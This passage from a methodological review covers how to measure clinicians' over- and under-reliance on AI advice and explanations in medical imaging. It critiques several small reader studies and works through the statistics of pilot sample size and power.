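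Appropriate reliance combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice, so a single score can hide a lack of improvement in one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

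Most experience with these measures comes from outside medicine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used lay people, and 20 had participants answer before seeing the advice, as the measures require. The veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues showed that radiologists who answer first may change very few answers, and both measures then depend on those few changes.

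### Numerical estimates

Sometimes the reader gives a number, such as the size of a tumour or the age of a fetus. Switching is then a poor measure, since she can move part of the way towards the model. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, weight of advice handles such partial moves. If $\hat y_1$ is the reader's first estimate, $\hat y_2$ her final one and $\hat y_m$ the model's, then

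$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\hat y_1 - \hat y_2}{\hat y_1 - \hat y_m}$$

Suppose a reader looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a pregnancy is 200 days along. The model estimates 214, and she settles on 210. Her weight of advice is (200 − 210) / (200 − 214), or 0.71, so she moved 71% of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she didn't move, and 1 means she adopted the model's estimate. The value is above 1 if she overshoots the model's estimate and negative if she moves away from it.

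Weight of advice becomes erratic when a clinician's first estimate is already close to the model's. If her first estimate is 200, the model's is 201 and her final estimate is 204, her weight of advice is 4, and one such case can distort an average. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of ten clinicians estimating fetal age, therefore excluded cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the model's.

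Weight of advice also doesn't show whether the reader should have moved. To decide that, a researcher could call the model "right" when it is within, say, seven days of the truth, but any such threshold is arbitrary. Nicolson and colleagues avoid the threshold by comparing the model's error with the reader's own. With $y$ as the true value, they define

$$R = 1 \text{ if } |\hat y_2 - \hat y_m| < |\hat y_1 - \hat y_m|, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

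$$E = 1 \text{ if } |\hat y_m - y| < |\hat y_1 - y|, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$R$ is 1 if the reader moved her estimate closer to the model's, and $E$ is 1 if the model was more accurate than her first estimate. Reliance is appropriate when $R$ and $E$ are equal. Moving towards a model that was no more accurate ($R=1$, $E=0$) is over-reliance, and not moving towards a more accurate one ($R=0$, $E=1$) is under-reliance.

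If the true age in the example is 203 days, the reader's first estimate was off by 3 days and the model's was off by 11. She moved from 14 days away from the model's estimate to 4, so $R$ is 1 and $E$ is 0. The case counts as over-reliance, and it did harm because her error grew from 3 days to 7.

Over-reliance in this sense doesn't always make the answer worse. Suppose the truth is 206 days and she moves from 200 to 205. Her first estimate was 6 days out and the model's was 8 days out, so the case still counts as over-reliance, although her final answer is only 1 day out. When two estimates lie on either side of the truth, choosing a value between them often helps. Nicolson and colleagues state that they judge a move by whether the model was more accurate than the first estimate, not by whether the answer improved.

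The definition also depends on information the clinician didn't have. Suppose a model's estimates are better than hers in four cases out of five, but she can't tell which four. Moving towards the model's estimate every time may be the best she can do, yet one case in five will count as over-reliance. The definition also treats a one-day change in her estimate the same as a ten-day change. A pilot should therefore report weight of advice and the change in error alongside the three categories.

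### Better on average, worse when the AI is wrong

Some studies don't use these formulas and instead compare participants' accuracy when the advice was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. In Rainey and colleagues' study, participants diagnosed each image, saw a heatmap and answered again. After going through all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence, and answered once more. The table gives the percentage of all participants' answers that were correct.

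| Examinations | Before any AI feedback | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.6 |
| AI right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| AI wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |

Overall accuracy rose by 8.4 points, but accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong fell by 4.8 points. The first row alone doesn't show this harm. The researchers reported a statistically significant gain when the AI was right but no significant change when it was wrong, so chance could explain the fall.

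The last column isn't quite comparable with the others, because participants gave the earlier answers image by image and the final one for the whole examination. A fracture may be visible on one image and not on another, so some of the gain may come from having seen all the images. Participants also answered for the whole examination just before they saw the AI's diagnosis. That answer would have been a better baseline, but the researchers left it out of the analysis.

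Students said they had changed their minds 23.5% of the time after seeing the heatmap and 32.7% after seeing the AI's diagnosis. For qualified radiographers, the figures were 14.3% and 19.3%. Because people may misreport their own switches, Rainey and colleagues also inferred the direction of switching from the change in accuracy. But the change in accuracy shows only the net effect. A rise of 13 points could mean that 13% of answers went from wrong to right, or that 30% did while 17% went from right to wrong. Counting the switches in each direction would have distinguished these cases.

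Other experiments have found much larger effects of wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was always right on the first ten, to build its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced ones, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If the cases with wrong advice were also harder, that would account for part of the gap.

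Measuring how much a heatmap adds to over-reliance requires comparing AI with a heatmap to AI alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category to make the errors believable. The heatmaps always came last, so practice could affect the comparison with AI alone, even though the sessions were at least a month apart.

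### Confidence

Apart from trust, confidence was the most common subjective measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Higher confidence, like higher trust, isn't good in itself. In the heart-attack pilot by Alattal and colleagues, clinicians felt more confident even though they had switched to a wrong diagnosis for one patient.

The researcher should therefore compare confidence with accuracy. A reader is well calibrated if she is right on about 80% of the answers she is 80% sure of. Suppose that with advice alone, readers are on average 76% sure and right 75% of the time, and with a heatmap they are 85% sure and right 76% of the time. The heatmap barely changes their accuracy but raises their overconfidence from one percentage point to nine, which could lead them to skip a second opinion.

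This comparison requires readers to give their confidence as a percentage. Many studies, such as the one by Nicolson and colleagues, use a scale from 1 to 5, which doesn't define what share of answers rated 4 should be right. For a numerical estimate, the reader can instead give a range that she is 80% sure contains the true value, and the researcher counts how often it does.

Average calibration doesn't show whether a reader is surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. A reader who is right on 75% of cases and says "75%" every time is perfectly calibrated on average, but she can't use her confidence to decide which answers to double-check. The researcher should also measure this difference in confidence and test whether a heatmap widens or narrows it. With 20 cases per condition, a pilot can do this only for the readers as a group.

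### Time and workload

Software can record reading times without any effort from the reader, but the times are hard to interpret. A reader who takes longer with a heatmap may be thinking harder, or she may be trying to work out what the colours mean. If she is faster, the heatmap may have led her straight to the lesion, or she may have stopped looking too early. Researchers should interpret times together with accuracy, and use medians because a single interruption, such as a phone call, can distort the mean.

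The task on screen has to be the same in every condition. Nicolson and colleagues couldn't compare reading times with and without AI because they had asked participants for extra information about each scan in the stage without AI.

Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire. In five of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers asked participants about mental demand. Nicolson and colleagues didn't ask about it, and regretted it. None of their participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and the researchers suspected that the unfamiliar display took effort away from the task, but they had no data to test this. One question after each block about how demanding the work was would have provided some data.

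### Where readers look

An eye tracker uses cameras to record where a reader's gaze pauses and for how long. These pauses, called fixations, can reveal changes in how she searches an image that her answers don't show.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammogram cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI that outlined suspicious areas and gave each a score. These prompts were advice about the patient, and the study did not test explanations of the AI's reasoning.

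The researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. The fixed order of the readings probably doesn't explain the fall, because practice would more likely have improved performance on the second reading.

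The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without AI and 39% with it, even though the AI had marked something suspicious in every one. The software displayed any area scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a low score beside an outline may have reassured readers. Or they may have become less willing to report anything the AI hadn't marked, which would also explain why they missed more cancers.

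Changes in gaze were much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets the first change as reduced search effort when the AI failed to highlight the right area. This fits the fall in sensitivity, but a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain it alone. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

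Median reading time rose with the number of prompts, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But mammograms with many prompts probably contain more that needs checking, so the prompts may not have caused the whole increase.

An earlier eye-tracking study was more favourable to AI. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at true lesions, with no clear change in total reading time. The two studies are compatible, since radiologists can look longer at lesions the AI marks correctly and still fail to examine those it misses.

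A heatmap might draw the eye simply because it is bright. To test this, a pilot would need to track readers' eye movements with the real heatmap and with a sham heatmap of the same colours and size. If readers neglect the uncoloured parts of the image equally in both conditions, the colour is the likely cause.

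## Small reader studies and their results

Small reader studies have had conflicting results on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In an early study in 2019, Sayres and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease unaided, with a model's grade, and with the grade plus a heatmap. The grade and heatmap together made them more accurate than they were unaided for patients with the disease, but less accurate for patients without it. Since then, one team has reported that heatmaps halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, and another that clinicians became less accurate when they saw more explanation. In most of these studies, something other than the explanations could have produced the result.

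### The same 65 images, three times

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor training in the specialty) to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart. In this study they had to judge by eye, which their training doesn't cover. The 65 images covered pregnancies from 13 to 42 weeks.

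In the first stage, the clinicians made their estimates from the images alone. At least 24 hours later they estimated again with the model's estimate beside each image, and after at least another 24 hours they did so a third time with an explanation as well. The model estimates a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks, by comparing parts of the image with parts of its training images. The explanation, described in the instructions as "this looks like that", showed the most important of these comparisons with the matching regions highlighted. This gave clinicians some idea of what the model had responded to, whereas an ordinary heatmap shows only where in the image it responded.

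| | Image alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Spread of error between clinicians (standard deviation) | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Estimates inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates cut the average error by a third (p = 0.008). Adding explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The explanations also didn't significantly change clinicians' reliance on the model. Their average weight of advice went from 0.65 to 0.71, and their appropriate reliance went from 65.8% to 69.2%.

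Most of the trust ratings moved slightly toward distrust, although Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10 (p = 0.084). Clinicians' comfort with using such software in their own practice also fell, from 4.30 at the start of the study to 3.50 at the end. By then, all ten had seen both the model's mistakes and its explanations, so either could be the reason.

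The model alone was off by an average of 9.4 days. A clinician who copied it would have beaten the group's average in every stage, so anything that made clinicians follow the model more closely was likely to make them more accurate.

The average gain was 1.4 days, but results differed widely between clinicians. Six improved in the third stage and four got worse. The table shows each clinician's change in average error alongside their written comments on the explanations.

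| Change in error, in days | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|
| −7.1 | Showed which area the model was looking at, and improved trust and understanding |
| −7.1 | Showed where to look, but were occasionally "completely off" |
| −5.9 | Would feel more confident scanning in real time, with a measurement as a guide |
| −2.8 | Had no real influence; some referred to completely different stages of pregnancy |
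| −1.1 | Helped |
| −0.2 | Very confusing, and often bore no relation to the image |
| +0.4 | Not particularly useful; proof that the model is accurate would be enough |
| +1.2 | Made no clear sense, so relied on own skill |
| +4.4 | "Made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", so did not reveal its predictions |
| +4.6 | Interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate |

Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rating and change in error was −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that clinicians could tell whether the explanations were helping them. But the clinician whose error rose most found the explanations interesting, and another improved by 2.8 days while denying that the explanations had much influence. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians before the third stage, such as age, experience or opinions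 about AI, predicted who would benefit.

Individual agreement with the model helps explain some of the changes. One of the two clinicians who improved by 7.1 days put 49% of her estimates inside the model's range in the second stage and 98% in the third. She seems to have improved by following a model that was more accurate than she was. The other's agreement rose only from 29% to 37%, so most of her gain must have come from better estimates of her own. The clinician who lost interest went from 97% to 69% and became less accurate because she abandoned good advice. If she hid the model's predictions, as her comment implies, she worked without AI for part of the third stage. Two clinicians stayed inside the model's range on every image in both stages, yet their errors still changed by −1.1 and +0.4 days, so changes of about a day probably mean very little.

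Repetition could also explain the gain. The explanations always came third, and clinicians judged the same 65 images in every stage with as little as a day between stages, whereas the FDA recommends at least four weeks. In the second stage, they saw the images beside fairly accurate estimates, so they could have learned to judge fetal age better by eye even without remembering particular images. That would have improved their results in the third stage with or without explanations. Nicolson and colleagues similarly suggest that some clinicians may have become more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

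Practice is a less convincing explanation for the earlier fall from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The share of estimates inside the model's range doubled between those stages, as one would expect if clinicians were adopting its advice. Repetition may also have hidden a benefit of the explanations, if clinicians were tired of the images by the third stage. The researchers could have measured the effect of repetition by asking a second group to repeat the second stage instead of seeing explanations.

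An earlier study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, took a partial precaution of this kind. Four radiologists with 2.5 to 20 years' experience classified 200 breast findings as benign or malignant, and again six weeks later. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much each radiologist's answers vary without new help, and researchers can compare any later change with that variation.

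### Following and resisting wrong advice

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger benefit from heatmaps. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, six breast radiologists from one centre read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, first unaided, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. Two of the radiologists had little experience, two had a moderate amount and two had a lot. The AI rated each mammogram on a scale resembling BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast finding is. The researchers moved 30% of these ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

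This produced 60 mammograms with altered advice and therefore 360 readings of them per session. In half of those readings, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding, and the researchers counted how often she followed it (automation bias). In the other half she saw it after an initial reading, and they counted how often she changed a correct answer to match it (anchoring bias). AuntMinnieEurope gives the counts:

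| | Advice alone | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice seen before deciding | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Changed a correct first answer to match wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps helped the two least experienced radiologists most. When they saw wrong advice first, they followed it 41.7% of the time without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The two most experienced radiologists followed it 30.0% of the time without heatmaps and in about one case in six with them.

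These are large differences, but the heatmaps may not have caused them. During the second session, the AI's advice was off by a category on nearly a third of the mammograms. Radiologists who noticed could have started the third session more suspicious of the AI and so resisted wrong advice more often, with or without heatmaps. Trust fell in much the same way in Rainey and colleagues' study. Practice on the same mammograms could also have helped, although the radiologists had at least a month between sessions.

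The heatmaps may also have revealed which advice had been altered. AuntMinnieEurope didn't report whether the team recomputed the heatmaps for altered cases. If the team didn't, the radiologists may have been noticing a mismatch between the heatmap and the advice, which is rare in real errors.

The true effect could also be larger than it looks, because some of the 180 answers would have matched the altered rating even without AI. Radiologists can easily differ by one category on a borderline finding. If such matches occurred on 10% of readings, the AI alone would have misled radiologists on roughly 26% of readings, and the AI with heatmaps on about 8%. The researchers could use the unaided session to estimate how often these matches occur.

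The heatmaps' effect looks smaller after statistical adjustment than in the raw counts. When readers saw the advice before deciding, the odds of following it were 65 to 115 without heatmaps and 32 to 148 with them, a ratio of 0.38. The researchers' adjusted ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), where 1 would mean no effect. Part of the raw difference seems to come from something they adjusted for. They also reported that accuracy on mammograms with unaltered advice was 86.2% unaided and 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the advice.

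Pesapane and colleagues describe their study as a controlled demonstration that this kind of error exists and can be reduced, not as an estimate of how often it happens in screening. This description is fair because half the mammograms in the study had cancer, a much higher share than in screening, and the AI made more errors than a hospital would accept.

Another mammography experiment found no such protection. According to the newsletter Veterinary View Box, the radiologists whom Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested tended to follow the AI's suggestions, right or wrong, whatever explanations they saw. Trying to influence the radiologists' attitudes to AI beforehand didn't prevent them from following wrong suggestions either.

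Clinicians' average accuracy may not show that an explanation has changed how they handle wrong advice. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) tested two ways of explaining a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A static display listed the items that mattered most to the prediction and interpreted them in a short text. An interactive display let clinicians question the model in several ways. Seventeen physicians, nurses, paramedics and other health professionals assessed three patients with each display, in counterbalanced order. The model was right about two patients in each set and wrong about the third.

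Accuracy after seeing the AI was almost identical, at 72.5% with the static display and 74.5% with the interactive one. With 51 answers per display, that is 37 right answers against 38. But on the patient the model got wrong, 11 of the 17 clinicians were appropriately sceptical with the static display and only 8 with the interactive one. The whole difference came from clinicians with less experience of intensive care:

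| Clinicians | Sceptical of the wrong prediction, static display | Sceptical of the wrong prediction, interactive display |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive care experience | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Less intensive care experience | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The researchers warn that the average did not reveal this risk because most predictions were right. On accuracy alone, the interactive display was ahead by one correct answer. Clinicians' confidence also rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the AI's prediction on the interactive display, without a corresponding rise in accuracy.

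The evidence that the interactive display causes this harm is weak. It consists of three fewer sceptical responses among ten people, each responding to a single wrong prediction, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues reported the comparison by experience without a significance test. The study also had no condition with the prediction alone, so even if the static display was better than the interactive one, it may have been no better than no explanation. The results more strongly support reporting right and wrong advice separately. Clinicians moved towards the AI's advice in both cases, which raised their accuracy when the advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong, by as much as 40 percentage points in one group of cases.

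### More detail and more time

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested whether clinicians benefit from progressively more explanation. They recruited 17 radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 other clinicians who diagnose breast cancer, more people than in any other study described in detail so far. Participants classified ultrasound images online as healthy, benign or malignant, in sets of ten. They saw the first set without AI, and the software showed a little more information with each later set.

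| What the AI showed | Correct diagnoses | Trust, out of 5 | How understandable the AI was, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| The same, plus a probability for each category | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| The same, plus the location of the tumour | 66.3% | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| The same, plus areas of high and low confidence | 66.8% | 2.89 | 2.72 |

Clinicians did better with AI than without it overall, but they made significantly more mistakes once the software marked a tumour's location (p = 0.005, and p = 0.009 for the most detailed version). Their trust did not change significantly. They found the most detailed version harder to understand than the diagnosis alone, and spent about 55% longer on each image with it. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the harm from explanations may outweigh the benefits, and that the simplest version was the best of the four.

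This conclusion is stronger than the design supports. A fall of about seven percentage points is less than one image in ten, and differences between the sets of images could produce it. The model was right on 81% of images in general, so a set of ten should contain about two errors, but one set may easily contain one and another three. Recruiting more clinicians can't correct for this if they all read the same ten images. The p-values don't account for it either, because the statistical model allows for differences between clinicians but not between images. The order was also fixed, so clinicians had already read 30 images when the locations appeared, and some may have been tired.

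The scoring is another complication. Clinicians who had AI advice rated how far they agreed with it and chose their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. If they agreed, the researchers recorded the AI's diagnosis as theirs. A clinician who would have said "malignant" but accepted the AI's "benign" was therefore counted as having said "benign". Agreement also correlated strongly (0.85) with the trust ratings clinicians gave for each image, so those ratings may largely reflect whether they agreed with the AI.

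The study also may not have tested explanations. The locations came from a network that outlines tumours, so they were additional advice about the patient, like a detector's boxes.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied mental effort and the AI's confidence in a second paper, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, apparently on the same 28 clinicians. Clinicians reported more stress when the software first marked tumour locations, though they didn't find the task more mentally demanding. When the AI was less than 90% confident, they trusted it less and took longer. According to the abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, but the rise in trust was small and not significant (p = 0.169).

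The evidence for over-reliance is no stronger. The paper reports that accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower when the AI was highly confident, a significant difference (p = 0.020), and 8.7 points lower when the AI was less confident, which was not significant (p = 0.675). The much smaller difference would not usually have the much smaller p-value, so the two values may have been swapped. If so, the significant drop came when the AI was less confident, probably because those images were harder, and there is no evidence that high confidence misled anyone.

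More detail gave better results in a study of sleep recordings. Specialists diagnose sleep disorders partly by counting arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that are visible in brain waves. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professionals mark arousals in about 12 hours of recordings each. They worked without AI, with an AI that only marked arousals, and with a transparent version. The transparent version showed the AI's confidence over time, the threshold it used, and which signals, such as individual brain-wave channels, had contributed most to each detection. The professionals had the AI's help either from the start or as a check after they had finished marking.

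When professionals used the AI as a check, their median performance at identifying individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one. The measure combined the share of real arousals they found with the share of their marks that were correct. The improvement is probably related to the AI's threshold, which the researchers set so that it would miss few arousals but raise more false alarms for the professionals to remove. A professional who could see that the AI was barely confident enough to mark an event had a good reason to look at it again. If this explanation is right, the confidence display may have been responsible for most of the gain, but the study can't confirm this because the transparent version added several features at once.

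The main weakness is the reference standard. Sleep laboratories mark arousals differently, and Kraft and colleagues judged performance mainly against annotations of the kind they had used to train the AI. By this standard, both the AI alone and the professionals working with it beat the unaided professionals. But anyone who follows the AI more closely will also move closer to the habits of the people who annotated its training data, whether or not those habits are better. To address this, the researchers checked their main analysis using a second standard built from the combined marks of several annotators.

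The improvement took extra time. The professionals needed longer with the transparent version and when they used the AI as a check, and most preferred to have help from the start because it was faster. Seven of the eight were still willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none. For the sepsis clinicians, the interactive display was slower and more demanding than the static one. Nicolson and colleagues found no significant change in time (17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate and 19.6 with explanations as well). *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines time in ophthalmology and the effect of explanations on both diagnosis and treatment decisions.

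### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, readers followed wrong advice about 18 percentage points less often when they saw heatmaps. Because only 30% of the advice was wrong, this would change accuracy over all 200 mammograms by at most five or six points. If 5% of the advice were wrong, the change would be less than one point. Nicolson and colleagues reported average error over all their images, which could easily hide a benefit confined to the model's worst estimates.

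The tasks also differ in how well a clinician can check the explanation. A radiologist can judge whether the spot a heatmap marks on a mammogram looks like cancer, and a sleep specialist can inspect the few seconds of brain waves that the AI marked. The clinicians who estimated fetal age had no comparable skill. One complained that the model had highlighted part of the skull that nobody can analyse with the naked eye. If clinicians can't check an explanation, it gives them no reason to reject the advice. This difference can't fully explain the results, however, because Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also used mammograms and found that explanations did not protect against wrong advice.

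The effect of the type of explanation can't be separated from everything else that varied between these studies, because no two teams used the same explanation for the same task. Two of the positive results, from the sleep study and the earlier study of 200 breast findings, involved confidence figures. In the breast study, heatmaps helped only when combined with the AI's certainty. But in the ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, adding probabilities to the diagnosis made almost no difference.

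Planted errors affect the results because a heatmap can reduce over-reliance only if readers over-rely on the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with the same share of wrong suggestions as the study by Pesapane and colleagues, but the wrong suggestions came only after a run of correct ones. Moderately experienced readers rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. A heatmap tested under those conditions would have had far more over-reliance to reduce.

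How often readers revise their first answers varies just as much. The radiologists in Milan changed a correct first answer to match wrong advice in about a third of the altered cases. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. The Milan radiologists may have been much more willing to revise because moving a rating by one category is a smaller change than reporting a finding one has just ruled out.

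Three of the studies showed everyone the fullest explanation last. Practice and growing suspicion of the AI would make late explanations look helpful, and fatigue would make them look harmful. This fixed order could therefore have contributed to both the halving of automation bias in Milan and the loss of accuracy among the clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study. Only the sepsis study clearly balanced the order, and it compared two explanations with each other.

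Chance may account for much of the rest. In the sepsis study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between the two displays ran from 15.7 points in favour of the static one to 17.6 in favour of the interactive one. If explanations had the same small benefit everywhere, studies this imprecise would still report gains, losses and no effect. The Milan result is the hardest to attribute to chance. It is also the easiest to check, because a new group of radiologists could read the same mammograms, half seeing the heatmaps in the second session and half in the third. The researchers would alter the advice only where the heatmap doesn't reveal the change.

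## What a sample of ten clinicians can and cannot establish

A pilot with ten clinicians can show that a display has a problem, but it can rarely show how common the problem is or how much an explanation changes accuracy on average. A team can work out most of these limits before it recruits anyone.

### Seeing a problem, and seeing none

Suppose a share $p$ of clinicians would misread a heatmap's colour scale. Each clinician avoids the mistake with probability $1-p$, so $n$ clinicians all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one of them makes it is

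$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With seven participants and a problem that affects 10% of users, the chance of seeing the problem at least once is 52%. The table gives this chance for other sample sizes and problem frequencies.

| Share of clinicians affected | 5 participants | 7 participants | 10 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 30% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 52% | 65% | 96% |
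| 30% | 83% | 92% | 97% | over 99% |

*A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2015) shows how to calculate the number of participants a pilot needs to detect a problem. A pilot needs 59 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of participants, but only nine if the problem affects 30%.

The formula assumes that the clinicians are independent and that everyone who encounters the problem reveals it. Five radiologists who trained in the same department may all read colours the same way, in which case they count as fewer than five independent clinicians. A clinician who misreads the scale without revealing it does not help detect the problem.

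If one radiologist misreads a heatmap's colour scale, that is enough to show that the scale can be misread. But a single wrong diagnosis isn't enough to show that the heatmap caused the error, because the radiologist might have made the same mistake without it.

Even when a small study clearly shows that a problem occurs, it provides very little information about how common the problem is. In the myopathy study, one of seven radiologists misread the scale, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 58% for the proportion of radiologists who would misread it. The method used to calculate this interval captures the true value in at least 95% of studies.

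If a heatmap misleads none of ten radiologists, that is only weak evidence that it is safe. A heatmap that misleads 26% of radiologists would still have about a 5% chance of misleading nobody in a group of ten, since $(1-0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share misled is therefore 26%. For larger groups of $n$ readers, this limit is about $3/n$, so it would fall to about 10% if none of thirty readers were misled.

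### The sonographer study, clinician by clinician

It is harder to estimate an average precisely from ten clinicians than to show that a problem exists. Nicolson and colleagues published the ten changes in clinicians' average error, which range from −7.1 to +4.6 days and are enough to redo the comparison between the stages with and without explanations.

The mean change is −1.4 days and the standard deviation of the changes is 4.3 days. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of ten gives the standard error, 1.4 days, which is roughly how much the mean would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new groups of ten. The 95% interval for the average change is

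$$-1.36 \pm 2.26 \times 1.37 = -4.5 \text{ to } +1.7 \text{ days}$$

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the familiar 1.96 because ten values give only a rough idea of the spread.

Nicolson and colleagues used an unpaired test, which treats the two stages as if two different groups of ten clinicians had taken part. Clinicians differ a great deal in how well they judge fetal age, and an unpaired test counts all of that variation as noise. A paired test first subtracts each clinician's error in one stage from her error in the other, so her general skill cancels out. If $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the standard deviations of clinicians' errors in the second and third stages and $r$ is the correlation between the stages, the variance of the changes is

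$$s_d^2 = s_2^2 + s_3^2 - 2\,r\,s_2 s_3$$

The published figures imply that $r$ is about 0.77, so clinicians who did badly in one stage tended to do badly in the other. An unpaired test ignores the last term.

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, as if from two groups of ten | 2.5 days | −6.6 to +3.8 days | 0.6 |
| Paired | 1.4 days | −4.5 to +1.7 days | 0.35 |

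The paired interval is 40% narrower, at no extra cost. Two separate groups would have to contain about 33 clinicians each to match it.

Even with the better test, the interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that explanations help. The interval also includes a reduction of 4.5 days, more than a quarter of the clinicians' average error with the model's estimates alone. The average effect of explanations could therefore be anything from a sizeable benefit to a modest harm, and the study doesn't show that they are useless. A cruder check is also inconclusive. Six clinicians improved and four got worse, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time. None of these calculations can correct for the fixed order of the stages.

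### How large an effect ten readers can detect

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a paired study, the number of readers required for this is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\, s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2 + 2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average change. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

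If readers vary as much as the sonographers did, a study with ten of them has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 4.3 days. That is over half of the 7.8-day reduction in error from the model's estimates, and few developers would expect an explanation to help that much. A study would need about 80 readers to have the same power to detect an effect of 1.4 days, which is what Nicolson and colleagues observed. With ten readers, its power would be about 15%.

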